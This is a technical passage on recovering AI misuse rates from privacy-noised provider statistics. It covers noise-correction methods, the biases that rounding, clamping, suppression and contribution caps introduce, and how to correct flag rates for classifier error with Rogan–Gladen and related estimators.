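An error above 1 is worse than guessing that the coefficient is zero. Errors this large come from the noise, which overwhelms the data, rather than from the correction itself. With 100,000 records and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 23, compared with 1 for the predictor. The correction estimates the predictor's variance of 1 by subtracting the noise variance, about 515, from the observed variance, about 516. The standard error of the observed variance is 2.3, so even 100,000 records are too few.

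The corrected confidence intervals still contained the true slope close to the intended 90% of the time, while the intervals that ignored the noise were much narrower and never contained it. An analyst can at least see from the wide corrected intervals that the data can't answer her question.

Providers usually add noise only to the totals in usage reports. A regulator who knows which regression she wants to run can ask the provider to add noise to the sums, squares and cross-products that the regression requires.

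Noise in statistics for large areas can have almost no effect on estimates. *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (Agarwal and Singh, 2021) added Laplace noise to an economic dataset on US commuting zones, starting at ε = 17.14, a level from a Census Bureau memo, and also trying privacy budgets up to 100 times larger and 100 times smaller. The estimates and confidence intervals hardly changed, probably because one person barely affects the figures for a whole commuting zone. One person can noticeably change the figures for rare misuse in a small region.

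### Adding more noise on purpose

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, needs no corrected formula. The analyst refits her ordinary regression several times, adding a different amount of extra noise to the published counts each time. She then draws a curve through the estimates and extends it back to the point where the total noise would be zero.

In the earlier regression example, the noise variance was half the true variance and the uncorrected slope was 0.667 of the true one. Doubling the noise variance reduces it to 0.5, and tripling it reduces it to 0.4. A quadratic curve through these three points, extended back to zero noise, gives 0.9 of the true slope, so SIMEX removes 70% of the bias. If the noise variance were as large as the true variance, the uncorrected slope would be 0.5 of the true one, and the same steps would raise it to 0.75. A curve of the right shape would give exactly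 1 in both cases, but in a complicated model the analyst doesn't know the right shape.

Jiang and colleagues report that Charest and Nombo applied SIMEX to differentially private data in 2020 but didn't give confidence intervals. The method works best with Gaussian noise, because adding more Gaussian noise gives Gaussian noise with a larger variance. The sum of two Laplace draws doesn't follow a Laplace distribution, so the extrapolation is less reliable with Laplace noise. SIMEX almost always returns an estimate, even when the noise is too large for the estimate to be useful.

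### Conditional scores and imaginary noise

As shown earlier, logistic regression has no exact corrected score under Gaussian noise. A conditional score avoids this problem. It treats each true count X as an unknown number and looks for a combination of the data that contains all the information about X. *The Extensively Corrected Score for Measurement Error Models* (2015) gives the existence of such a combination, a sufficient statistic, as the main requirement. For logistic regression with Gaussian noise, it is

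D = W + βσ²Y.

Once D is fixed, the probability that Y = 1 no longer depends on X. It equals F(α + βD − β²σ²/2), where F is the logistic curve. The analyst can therefore estimate α and β from

Y − F(α + βD − β²σ²/2),

D × [Y − F(α + βD − β²σ²/2)],

by making the sum of each over the regions equal to zero. She doesn't have to assume anything about how flag counts are distributed across regions. But D contains β, so these equations can also have several solutions. Laplace noise has no suitable D.

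Monte Carlo corrected scores use simulation instead of algebra. *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) credits the method to Novick and Stefanski (2002). The analyst adds imaginary noise, iσT, to each count W, where i is the square root of −1 and T is a standard normal draw. She then calculates the ordinary score from the result and averages the real part over many draws of T. For a square, the real part is W² − σ²T², which averages to W² − σ², the same correction as before.

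With logistic regression the method can't be exactly unbiased, but the remaining bias may be tiny. The logistic curve causes trouble only when the imaginary noise draw has size at least π/β. At β = 0.01 and σ = 35.4, that is almost nine standard deviations of the noise, so such draws essentially never occur. At a steeper slope, such as β = 0.1, they would occur often.

*Parametric Modal Regression with Error in Covariates* (2022) describes the basic method as especially suitable for one noisy variable with normal error. For other distributions, *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error* (2025) proposes extending the method with more general complex numbers chosen to match the first four moments of the noise. The resulting "debiased" score reduces the bias but is not guaranteed to remove it. An analyst with Laplace noise usually doesn't need this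 extension because exact formulas are available.

### Modelling the whole release

Corrected and conditional scores make no assumption about the distribution of the true counts. *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, a comparison of correction methods for medical studies, notes that this protects against assuming the wrong distribution but makes the estimates less precise than those from a correctly specified full model. An analyst with data from only a few regions may prefer the full model for its extra precision.

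A Bayesian analysis treats the true counts as unknown and gives them a prior distribution. One common algorithm alternates between drawing plausible true counts, given the published figures and the current estimates, and drawing new estimates given those counts. The R package *dapper* (2024) automates this once the user supplies the model and the noise distribution. One of its examples recovers an odds ratio from a table of four counts with discrete Gaussian noise of scale 6.32.

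The Census Bureau's test of average family sizes shows the benefit of correction when counts are small. Janicki and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 122 to 2010 counts for each state and racial group. Ratios calculated directly from the noised counts ranged from −5.2 to 17.2. With a Bayesian model, they ranged from 0.5 to 6.2, and their root mean squared error fell from 0.7 to 0.2. The average interval width fell from 1.2 to 0.3, while coverage rose from 87.5% to 89.3%, against a target of 90%. Only 1.4% of the uncorrected ratios were impossible, but errors of about 6 in that many ratios would be enough to produce a root mean squared error of 0.7. This test is the closest in this section to the problem of small denominators in misuse data.

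Ruling out negative counts biases the total upward when the analyst adds up many small categories. Suppose 100 categories have no flags, the noise is Laplace with b = 25 and she gives each count a flat prior over all non-negative values. Her estimates will average about 32 flags per category and add up to about 3,200. The raw noised counts would add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 354. She could reduce this error by fitting a single prior to all the categories together, since the fitted prior can reflect that most are empty. She could also model the total directly.

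The same approach can include rounding, suppression and other steps applied after the noise is added. If the formulas become too complicated, the analyst can simulate the entire release for many possible misuse rates and keep the rates that could plausibly have produced the published figures. These simulations also show how likely she is to detect a real difference. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, recommends using this probability, called the power of a test, to explain the drawbacks of privacy noise to people who don't work with ε.

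### Choosing a method

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Main assumptions | Random error | Computation | Counts near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | Known noise; a correction exists | Larger than with no correction | Fast | Uses negative counts; may have no valid solution |
| SIMEX | Known noise variance; a suitable curve | Often smaller, but some bias remains | Many refits | Gives an answer even if the noise dominates |
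| Conditional score | Gaussian noise; a suitable model | Larger than with a correct full model | Fast | Uses negative counts; may have several solutions |
| Monte Carlo corrected score | Gaussian noise; a smooth score | Adds simulation error | Moderate | Same problems as the corrected score |
| Bayesian or simulated release | Noise and later processing; often a prior for the true counts | Smallest if the model is right | Slow | Excludes impossible counts; depends heavily on the prior |

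For most questions about misuse, an analyst can choose in this order:

- If she wants a single rate or a total, or if only the outcome is noisy, she can use the noised counts as they are and include the noise in the standard error.
- If the noise makes up less than about 1% of the variance of a predictor, the bias in a simple regression is also below 1% and she can ignore it.
- For a linear or Poisson regression that passes the three-standard-error check, she should use a corrected score and plot the equation to confirm the solution.
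- For a logistic regression, she should use the exact corrected score with Laplace noise and the conditional score with Gaussian noise.
- If the table has only a few dozen rows, most counts are close to zero or the provider has rounded or suppressed figures, she should model the whole release and try at least two priors. If the answer changes substantially with the prior, she needs more months of data or broader regions.

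## When the published figure is not the true count plus known noise

All the corrections so far start from a noised count, W = X + V, and as Torres sets them up, the analyst must know the noise distribution completely. Outsiders rarely get W itself. Providers round noised counts, convert them to shares, and merge or withhold small categories, all of which the privacy guarantee allows. The resulting errors can be much larger than the privacy noise, and many don't average to zero.

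An analyst who knows the processing rules can build them into a likelihood. Let A(r) be the set of noised counts that the provider would have published as r. For a random sample of n conversations with flag rate p, the probability of seeing r is

f(r | p) = Σₖ Binomial(k; n, p) × Pr(k + V ∈ A(r)).

With no processing, A(r) contains only r. If the provider rounds to the nearest 100, A(100) contains noised counts from 50 to 150. If it withholds counts below 50, A("withheld") contains everything below 50. Statisticians call such observations censored because the analyst knows only the range each value fell in. The formula handles rounding, clamping and suppression, but not contribution caps, because the provider applies those before adding noise and so changes X itself.

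### Rounding

OpenAI rounds the shares in Signals to three decimal places. In a global monthly table based on 100,000 messages, a share of 0.001 is 100 messages, so rounding can move a figure by up to 50 messages. If such a table included a category for flagged messages, with a flag rate of 0.1%, the rounding error could be larger than both the privacy noise and the sampling error, which would have standard deviations of about 2.4 and 10 messages.

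Averaging over months doesn't remove this rounding error. At a flag rate of 0.1%, the noised count lies between 50 and 150 in practically every month, so the published share is 0.001. It would also be 0.001 in nearly every month at a rate of 0.08% or 0.12%.

Because of rounding, rates below 0.05% usually appear as 0.000. If people send 2.5 billion messages a day, a category with a rate of 0.04% contains a million messages a day, yet Signals would show it as 0.000 in about 93% of months. A single 0.000 is consistent with any rate up to about 0.064%, at the one-sided 5% level, and twelve in a row lower that limit only to 0.045%. For rare misuse, rounding sets the limit on what an outsider can detect, and correcting for the privacy noise would change almost nothing.

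The likelihood can recover a good deal when the rate lies near a rounding boundary. Suppose the published share is 0.001 in nine months of a year and 0.002 in the other three, and the underlying rate is constant. The plain average is 0.125%. But a share of 0.002 means that the noised count was above 150, so the analyst needs the expected count m that would exceed 150 a quarter of the time:

Φ((150 − m)/√(m + σ²)) = 0.75.

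With σ = 2.43, the solution is m ≈ 142, or a rate of 0.142%. The 95% interval, 0.133% to 0.151%, excludes the plain average. Without rounding, the interval would be only slightly narrower, at 0.135% to 0.149%.

If all twelve months show 0.001, the same method gives a range from 0.055% to 0.142%. Larger privacy noise would narrow this range. With Gaussian noise of 50 messages, the published shares would vary among several values, and their average over many months would be within one message of the true value. Twelve months would then give a range of about 0.067% to 0.133%.

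A provider can get a similar benefit from stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. A share of 0.0014 would become 0.001 with probability 0.6 and 0.002 with probability 0.4, so the rounded share is correct on average. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) uses this method to turn noised counts into whole numbers.

Rounding is easy to spot, because every figure is a multiple of the same step and the shares in a table often don't add to exactly 1. In a table of seven topics, totals of 0.999 and 1.001 are normal. Rounding matters less when a table covers few messages. If a US state has 500 sampled messages, a step of 0.001 is half a message, and the privacy noise is the larger error.

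### Normalising and merging

OpenAI divides each noised count by the sum of the noised counts in its group, so that the shares add up to 1 before rounding. Each share then contains noise from every category. If T is the true total and s is a category's true share, the error in its published share is approximately

(V − s × ΣV) / T,

where V is the category's own noise and ΣV is the sum of the noise in all categories. For a rare category, s is close to zero, so the error is about V/T and normalising hardly matters. For two categories with equal shares, such as messages from people with typically masculine and typically feminine names, the two errors are exactly opposite. A fall in one share is therefore not separate evidence of a rise in the other.

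More seriously, normalising can hide the denominator. Suppose a table of flags by US state shows a share of 0.020 for one state. If 5,000 sampled messages came from that state, the share represents about 100 flags, and the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. If only 50 messages came from it, the share represents one flag, and the standard deviation is 4.9 points. For a worldwide table by topic, a reader can recover the denominator by multiplying the topic's share by 100,000. She can't do this for states, because OpenAI publishes only a ranking of states by messages per person. The provider can fix this by publishing the noised total beside the shares.

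Providers may also leave some conversations out of the denominator. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that were too unclear to classify or that fitted none of their categories. If a provider dropped 20% of its conversations this way and none of the dropped ones contained misuse, the flag rate would look 25% higher than it was.

Merging goes further and removes the category. In Signals, OpenAI puts rare work activities into an "Other IWA" group "for privacy and robustness". If a provider did the same with types of misuse, phishing might be merged into an "other" group that makes up 3% of messages. An outsider would know only that phishing was between 0% and 3% of messages.

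If the provider decides each month which categories are rare, a category will appear only in its busy months, and its average over those months will be too high. The analyst can remove this bias by adding the category to "other" in every month, but she then loses the separate figures. The provider can avoid the problem by fixing the list of categories in advance.

### Clamping at zero

Negative counts look like mistakes, so providers may replace them with zero, a step known as clamping. McGlinchey and Mason (2021), in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy*, give the average of a clamped count under Laplace noise of scale b:

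E[max(W, 0)] = X + (b/2) e^(−X/b).

With b = 25, the bias is 12.5 flags when the true count is 0, 4.6 when it is 25 and 0.2 when it is 100. This bias adds up across a table. If 100 countries have no flags, about half will show zero and the rest will average 25, so their published counts will total about 1,250.

Redrawing the noise until the count is positive is worse. McGlinchey and Mason show that this doubles the ε they can guarantee, so the provider has to double the noise scale to keep the original guarantee. With redrawing at b = 50, the published count for an empty country averages 50, and the total for 100 empty countries averages 5,000.

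They also prove that no rule for turning a Laplace-noised count into a non-negative figure is unbiased. If the true count is zero, an unbiased rule's figures must average zero, which non-negative figures can do only if they are always zero. But any noised count that could come from a true count of 10 could also come from a true count of zero, so the rule would have to publish zero for a true count of 10 too.

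The analyst, however, can use negative numbers, and with Laplace noise this lets her remove the bias exactly. The probability that W is zero or less is ½e^(−X/b), so the bias equals b times the probability of a published zero. Replacing each published zero with −b, which is −25 in this example, makes the average correct whatever the true count is.

This works because a negative Laplace-noised count is on average b below zero, whatever the true count was, so clamping destroys no useful information. The repaired figure is more precise than the original noised count, with a standard deviation of 30.6 rather than 35.4 for an empty country.

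Sun and Reiter (2025), in *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes*, prove a matching result for discrete Laplace noise. A Bayesian analysis that infers true counts from noised ones in medical trials gives the same answer whether or not the noised counts are clamped to their possible range. For this noise at ε = 0.04, the value that replaces a zero is −1/(e^ε − 1), or −24.5.

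Gaussian noise doesn't have this property. With σ = 35.4, a true count of 50 is 0.37 times as likely as a true count of zero to give a noised count of 0, but only 0.05 times as likely to give −50. Clamping turns both noised counts into 0, so the analyst loses the information that distinguished them. The bias for an empty category is about 0.4σ, or 14 flags. No single replacement value removes the bias for every true count, so she has to use the likelihood with a censored term, Φ(−X/σ), for each published zero.

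If a table of small noised counts has many exact zeros and no negative figures, that is a strong sign of clamping. OpenAI defines its shares as numbers between 0 and 1, so it presumably adjusts negative counts, but it doesn't explain how in its description of the noise. At σ = 2.43, clamping would add only about one message to each empty cell on average.

Some data holders also adjust noised counts so that the parts of a table add up to a published total. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) attributes the bias in adjusted counts to the ban on negative numbers, not to the requirement that the parts add up. But the two steps together can still mislead, because if the worldwide total is about right, the 1,250 false flags in the empty countries must be subtracted from the counts for countries where misuse really happened.

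### Suppressing small counts

A provider may also withhold any count below a threshold. The largest documented example comes from the 2020 US census. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Census Bureau protected counts of detailed racial and ethnic groups, and lists thresholds of 93, 21 and 11 for three privacy budgets. Each threshold hides a group with no members 99.99% of the time.

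The counts that survive are too high on average. For a group with a true count below the threshold, this is obvious, since it can appear only if its noise is positive and large. But the bias also affects groups above the threshold, because they disappear when their noise is negative enough. For Gaussian noise, Haney and colleagues give the average noise in a published count as

σ × φ((T − n)/σ) / (1 − Φ((T − n)/σ)),

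where n is the true count, T is now the threshold and φ is the standard normal density. A threshold of 93 corresponds to σ = 25. A group with exactly 93 members therefore appears half the time, and when it does, its published count averages 113.

The next table shows the effect with Laplace noise of scale 25 and a threshold of 50.

| True count | Chance of appearing | Average when published |
|---|---|---|
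| 0 | 7% | 75 |
| 30 | 22% | 75 |
| 60 | 66% | 78 |
| 100 | 93% | 105 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 200 |

When a true count below the threshold is published, the published figure averages 75, whatever the true count is. Suppose 100 countries have 30 flags each, or 3,000 in all. About 22 of them will appear in the table, with counts averaging 75 and totaling roughly 1,700. A reader would, on average, overestimate misuse in each listed country by more than a factor of two, and would underestimate the total across all 100 by almost half.

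An analyst can correct for withheld counts if she knows which ones the provider withheld. Suppose a country's true monthly count is steady, and the provider publishes counts of 62, 71, 88 and 95 for four months of a year and withholds the other eight. The published counts average 79, but treating the withheld months as zeros would give an average of about 26.

The likelihood has a density for each published count and a censored term, Pr(W < 50), for each withheld one. For true counts below 50, the Laplace density changes by the same factor for every published value, so only the share of months that appear affects the estimate. Four out of twelve is one third, which gives

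½ e^(−(50 − X)/25) = 1/3,

X = 50 − 25 × ln 1.5 ≈ 40.

The 95% interval, 14 to 58, is wide but excludes the published average of 79 and every published count.

This repair depends on knowing how many months are missing. If the provider lists only the categories that passed the threshold and gives no list of candidates, the data are truncated instead of censored, and the analyst must divide each density by the probability of passing. With Laplace noise and a true count X below 50, the result is (1/25)e^(−(W − 50)/25), which doesn't depend on X. A published count of 62 is then equally compatible with 5 true flags and with 45. A provider can prevent this by publishing the full list of categories and marking the withheld ones. It can also draw new noise for the counts it publishes, which removes the upward bias but uses some additional privacy budget.

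Current AI reports often omit this information. OpenAI leaves countries with insufficient data out of its usage ranking but doesn't state the cutoff alongside the ranking. Tucker-Ray and colleagues give their cutoff as 50 conversations per cluster. They presumably applied it to noisy cluster sizes, since the total privacy budget covers all their statistics.

Urania applies its threshold to noised group sizes, so an empty group can pass because of its noise. Liu and colleagues then have the system choose random keywords for the group, and the language model would describe conversations that never took place. With a threshold of 50, this is very unlikely at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.04 about 7% of empty groups would pass.

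*Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) describes a method that limits the noise so that an empty category can never pass the threshold. The provider can also publish the noised count of each category that passes, with no additional privacy loss. The paper's optimal method for listing as many categories as possible doesn't allow the provider to release these counts. A regulator who wants to estimate rates should therefore prefer a method that adds noise and then applies a threshold, even if it reveals fewer categories.

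### Contribution caps

Suppose ten accounts have 1,000 misuse conversations each, and the provider counts at most 20 per account. The count before noise is then 200 instead of 10,000. Even a perfect correction for the privacy noise would recover only the 200, because the noise distribution contains no information about the 9,800 conversations that were left out.

Adding 500 accounts with two misuse conversations each brings the true total to 11,000. Different caps would have these effects under user-level privacy with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

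| Cap per account | Conversations counted | Conversations missing | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,020 | 9,980 | 3 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 9,800 | 28 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 283 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 1,414 |

The cap of 1,000 has by far the smallest total error, even though it has by far the most noise. A report with a low cap would look more precise because its stated margin of error covers only the noise.

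*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that a strict cap cuts off the tail of the data, "where it may be most anomalous or interesting". For misuse, that tail may include the most determined abusers. The paper also notes that to enforce a cap, a provider must know which records belong to the same person, so it has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete. Someone can get around an account-level cap by spreading the same activity over many accounts.

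Caps can also create false trends. If the 10,000 conversations moved from ten accounts to 1,000 accounts with ten each, the provider would count all of them, and the published figure would rise from 200 to 10,000 with no change in the amount of misuse.

Researchers have studied how to choose better caps. Liu (2022), in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*, gives a method for tables with a fixed set of categories. Its error is nearly within a factor of two of the error under the best cap chosen in hindsight. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) looks for the capping rule with the smallest worst-case error when the provider assumes nothing about the data's distribution. The Census Bureau faced a similar choice because people could report up to eight race codes. Haney and colleagues calculate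 that a limit of three would have cut the margins of error by a third, but it would also have introduced bias, and the Bureau kept all eight.

The most useful addition for an outsider would be a second count with a different cap. Raising the cap from 20 to 40 adds up to 20 conversations for each account that had reached the old cap. In the example, the count rises by 200, which suggests ten such accounts. If the provider uses ε = 1 for each count, the noise in this estimate has a standard deviation of about three accounts.

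The analyst still can't tell from two counts how far above the cap the ten accounts were. With the cap of 40, she knows they had at least 400 misuse conversations in total. If the service allows at most 3,000 conversations per account per month, they had at most 30,000. To narrow this range, she needs an assumption about heavy users. Liu shows that mild assumptions about the distribution of the data can reduce the bias from a cap, but a curve fitted to ordinary users may fit ten organised abusers poorly.

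The provider could also publish the number of accounts with at least one flagged conversation. If everyone has one account, each user can change this count by only 1, so no cap is needed. In the example, the true count is 510 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. The published count is therefore accurate, but it measures something different, since an account with 1,000 violations counts the same as an account with one.

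### Getting the counts before processing

The best remedy for anything the provider does after adding noise is access to the noised counts. The U.S. Census Bureau normally adjusts its noised counts so that tables are consistent and contain no negative numbers, but in June 2023 it set a precedent by also releasing the counts from before that adjustment. Its *2020 Census Redistricting Noisy Measurement File (NMF)* (2023) announced the release, along with guidance and tools for calculating unbiased estimates and confidence intervals.

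The counts in this file are less convenient than those in ordinary tables. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Redistricting Data (P.L. 94-171) Noisy Measurement File, United States*, they are whole numbers with discrete Gaussian noise, they are often negative for small populations, and the counts for parts of a county may not add up to the county's own count. The Bureau later released a second file for its demographic and housing tables. *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census DHC Noisy Measurement File* describes both files as research products, not official counts, and notes that the adjustment makes figures for small areas more accurate. The adjusted table may therefore be better for a reader who wants the figure for one small town, but a researcher fitting a model to thousands of towns needs the unadjusted counts.

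An AI provider could copy this arrangement. OpenAI calculates the Signals shares from noised counts that its privacy guarantee already covers, so publishing those counts would use no extra privacy budget. The company could keep the rounded shares on its website and offer the counts as a separate download.

An earlier idea was to release only the noised totals that a regression needs. In *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families*, Asiaee and Pal (2026) extend this to a wider family of models. The analyst then fits the model with a likelihood that includes the noise. Asiaee and Pal contrast this with releasing artificial records, which can produce badly wrong confidence intervals when analysed in the ordinary way. Their method clips the data before computing the totals, so a provider using it would still have to choose the clipping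 limits carefully.

If the provider won't release the noised counts and the likelihood is too complicated to write down, the analyst can simulate the whole release instead. In the method from *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025), she picks the parameter value whose simulated output best matches the published figures, then repeats the simulation at that value to get a confidence interval. The accuracy of the result depends on how well her model describes the data, which is a particular concern when a cap has hidden the heaviest users.

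If the provider doesn't disclose its rules, the analyst may still be able to report bounds. Suppose a table leaves out some countries without stating a threshold, and the smallest count in it is 52. If the provider applied one threshold to all the noised counts, the threshold was at most 52. With Laplace noise of scale 25, a country with 110 flags would have a noised count below 52 about 5% of the time. The analyst can therefore report that a missing country, chosen in advance, had between 0 and about 110 flags.

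## From flagged conversations to actual misuse

Even a perfect correction for privacy noise recovers only the share of conversations the classifier flagged. To estimate the misuse rate, an analyst also needs to know how often the classifier is wrong. When misuse is rare, she needs to know this very precisely, and providers have published little that would help.

Unlike privacy noise, classifier error depends on whether a conversation is actually misuse, because a classifier can miss only misuse and wrongly flag only innocent conversations. The average error is zero only if the misses and false flags happen to cancel out. Corrected scores designed for independent noise therefore don't correct this error.

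### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The classifier's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a conversation that is misuse. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it doesn't flag a conversation that isn't misuse. This use of "sensitivity" comes from medical testing and is unrelated to the sensitivity Δ that sets the scale of privacy noise. Machine-learning papers usually call Se "recall".

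If p is the misuse rate and q is the flag rate, then

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Collecting the terms in p gives q = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp), and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that it fails if Se equals 1 − Sp. The classifier then flags misuse and innocent conversations equally often, so the flag rate contains no information about misuse.

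Take a million conversations with a misuse rate of 0.1%, and a classifier with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.999. It flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse conversations and 999 of the 999,000 innocent ones, for a total of 1,899. Only 47% of the flags are correct. This share is the classifier's precision, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives as

Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

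With the correct Se and Sp, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns the flag rate of 0.19% back into 0.10%. But suppose the analyst believes that Sp is 0.9995. Her estimate becomes

(0.001899 − 0.0005) / 0.8995 ≈ 0.16%.

The two values of Sp differ by one flagged conversation per 2,000 innocent ones. If she used 0.998 for Sp, her estimate would be negative. An error in Se changes the estimate much less at this rate. With Se = 0.8 and the correct Sp, she would get 0.11%.

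False flags also hide trends. If misuse doubled to 0.2%, the flag rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of only 47%.

### How much of the error is privacy noise

The provider normally estimates Se and Sp from conversations that people have labelled. Suppose it has m₁ labelled cases of misuse and m₀ labelled innocent conversations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the Rogan–Gladen estimate for this situation, assuming that the labelled sample is independent of the traffic. With a term added for privacy noise, the variance is approximately

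[q(1 − q)/n + σ²/n² + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first two terms are the variance of a noised rate. The third comes from uncertainty about Sp and the fourth from uncertainty about Se. The table shows each term's share of the variance in the example, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.04 and 200 labelled cases of misuse.

| Labelled innocent conversations | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Uncertainty about Sp | Uncertainty about Se | Standard error, per million |
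|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 1% | 97% | under 1% | 358 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 9% | 73% | 3% | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 41% | 27% | 22% | 10% | 75 |

With 10,000 labelled innocent conversations, the 95% interval for the misuse rate is about 0.03% to 0.17%. Removing all the privacy noise would hardly narrow it. The provider would need about 800,000 labels before uncertainty about Sp mattered as little as the noise. At ε = 1 with conversation-level privacy, the noise accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in every row.

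Labelling on that scale is unrealistic if people have to read every conversation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

### Using a small labelled sample well

Statisticians have recently returned to the Rogan–Gladen formula because researchers now use language models to grade other models' output, and these graders make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the formula with a confidence interval and a rule for dividing the labels between positive and negative cases. In the misuse example, minimising the variance above would require labelling about 105 innocent conversations for every case of misuse.

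The usual warning sign for the formula is a small value of Se + Sp − 1. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that at a value of about 0.44, small errors in the inputs became large errors in the estimate. The misuse example has a much higher value, 0.899, but its estimate is still sensitive to such errors because false flags are as common as misuse. An analyst should therefore compare the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, with the misuse rate she is trying to measure.

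*Causal Judge Evaluation* also found an advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which stayed almost unbiased when the share of positive cases differed between the labelled sample and the test data. The paper's own method was off by up to 0.14 under the same conditions. This advantage is useful for estimating misuse rates, because labelled collections usually contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does.

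If the labels come from a random sample of the traffic itself, other methods are more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with a method called PPI++, which starts from the share of misuse in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

labelled misuse rate + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample).

The analyst chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. In the example, with 10,000 random labels, the best λ is about 0.47 and the standard error is about 240 per million, compared with 316 per million from the labels alone. Privacy noise at ε = 0.04 contributes about half a percent of the PPI++ variance.

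The provider can do better still by labelling flagged and unflagged conversations separately, since

p = q × (share of misuse among flagged) + (1 − q) × (share of misuse among unflagged).

Labeling 500 flagged conversations and 9,500 unflagged ones reduces the standard error to about 117 per million. Most of the remaining error comes from missed cases, meaning misuse that was not flagged. The 9,500 unflagged conversations should contain about one missed case. If the reviewers find none, the one-sided 95% upper bound is still about 315 missed cases in the million conversations.

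Privacy noise would matter again if the provider added it to the labelled counts, because each missed case among the 9,500 represents about 105 in the full sample. Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4, which, multiplied by 105, would add an error of about 149 per million.

These more precise methods need new labels whenever the traffic changes, because they use the labelled misuse rate directly. The Rogan–Gladen formula lets a provider reuse last year's Se and Sp if they haven't changed.

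Several recent applications show how little a small sample can establish:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For a film dataset with only three labelled examples of such titles, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. Its specificity was 91 out of 94. One more error would have lowered this by 1.1 percentage points, about ten times the misuse rate in the example. Even 94 correct labels out of 94 would be compatible with a specificity as low as 96.9%.

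The study of AI reviewers calculated its intervals by resampling the papers 10,000 times, drawing new values of Se and Sp each time and applying the formula. An outsider with one noised count can do something similar by simulating the sampling error and privacy noise. But if the labelled sample contains no false flags, every simulated Sp will be exactly 1, and the interval will be too narrow. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, and several common alternatives treat Se and Sp as known. A Bayesian analysis avoids both problems. The analyst gives Se and Sp distributions based on the labels, and puts Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) in place of the flag rate in the likelihood for the noised count.

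A flag count of zero can be especially misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated grader for customer-service-style agents caught only about a fifth of the defects. In one setting it reported none, although people had confirmed 23. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. The paper concludes that a reader can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels. A reliable Se would make a limit possible. For example, no flags in 10,000 conversations at Se = 0.2 would mean a rate below about 0.15%. But the paper measured Se for patterns of failure, while the flag rate counted single conversation turns, so that Se couldn't be used in this calculation.

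Human labels also contain errors. If the true misuse rate were 0.1% and reviewers wrongly marked one innocent conversation in 1,000 as misuse, the rate in a labelled sample would be 0.2%. A provider can reduce such errors by having a second person check every conversation the first one marks. Reviewers shouldn't know the classifier's verdict. The recommender study displayed it on the labelling form and had too few labels to rule out that this influenced reviewers.

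### Published rates

The best-known rates from an AI provider concern distress, not misuse, but they show how small the numbers can be. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
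| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones. OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It doesn't give the classifier's error rates or say whether it corrected for them. If the classifier wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, those false flags could account for the whole 0.01%.

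The error rates also have to match the unit the report counts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and the provider counts a user as soon as one message is flagged. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 innocent messages in a week has a 1% chance of being counted, more than six times the 0.15% figures in the table. OpenAI may use a stricter rule for users, but it doesn't describe one.

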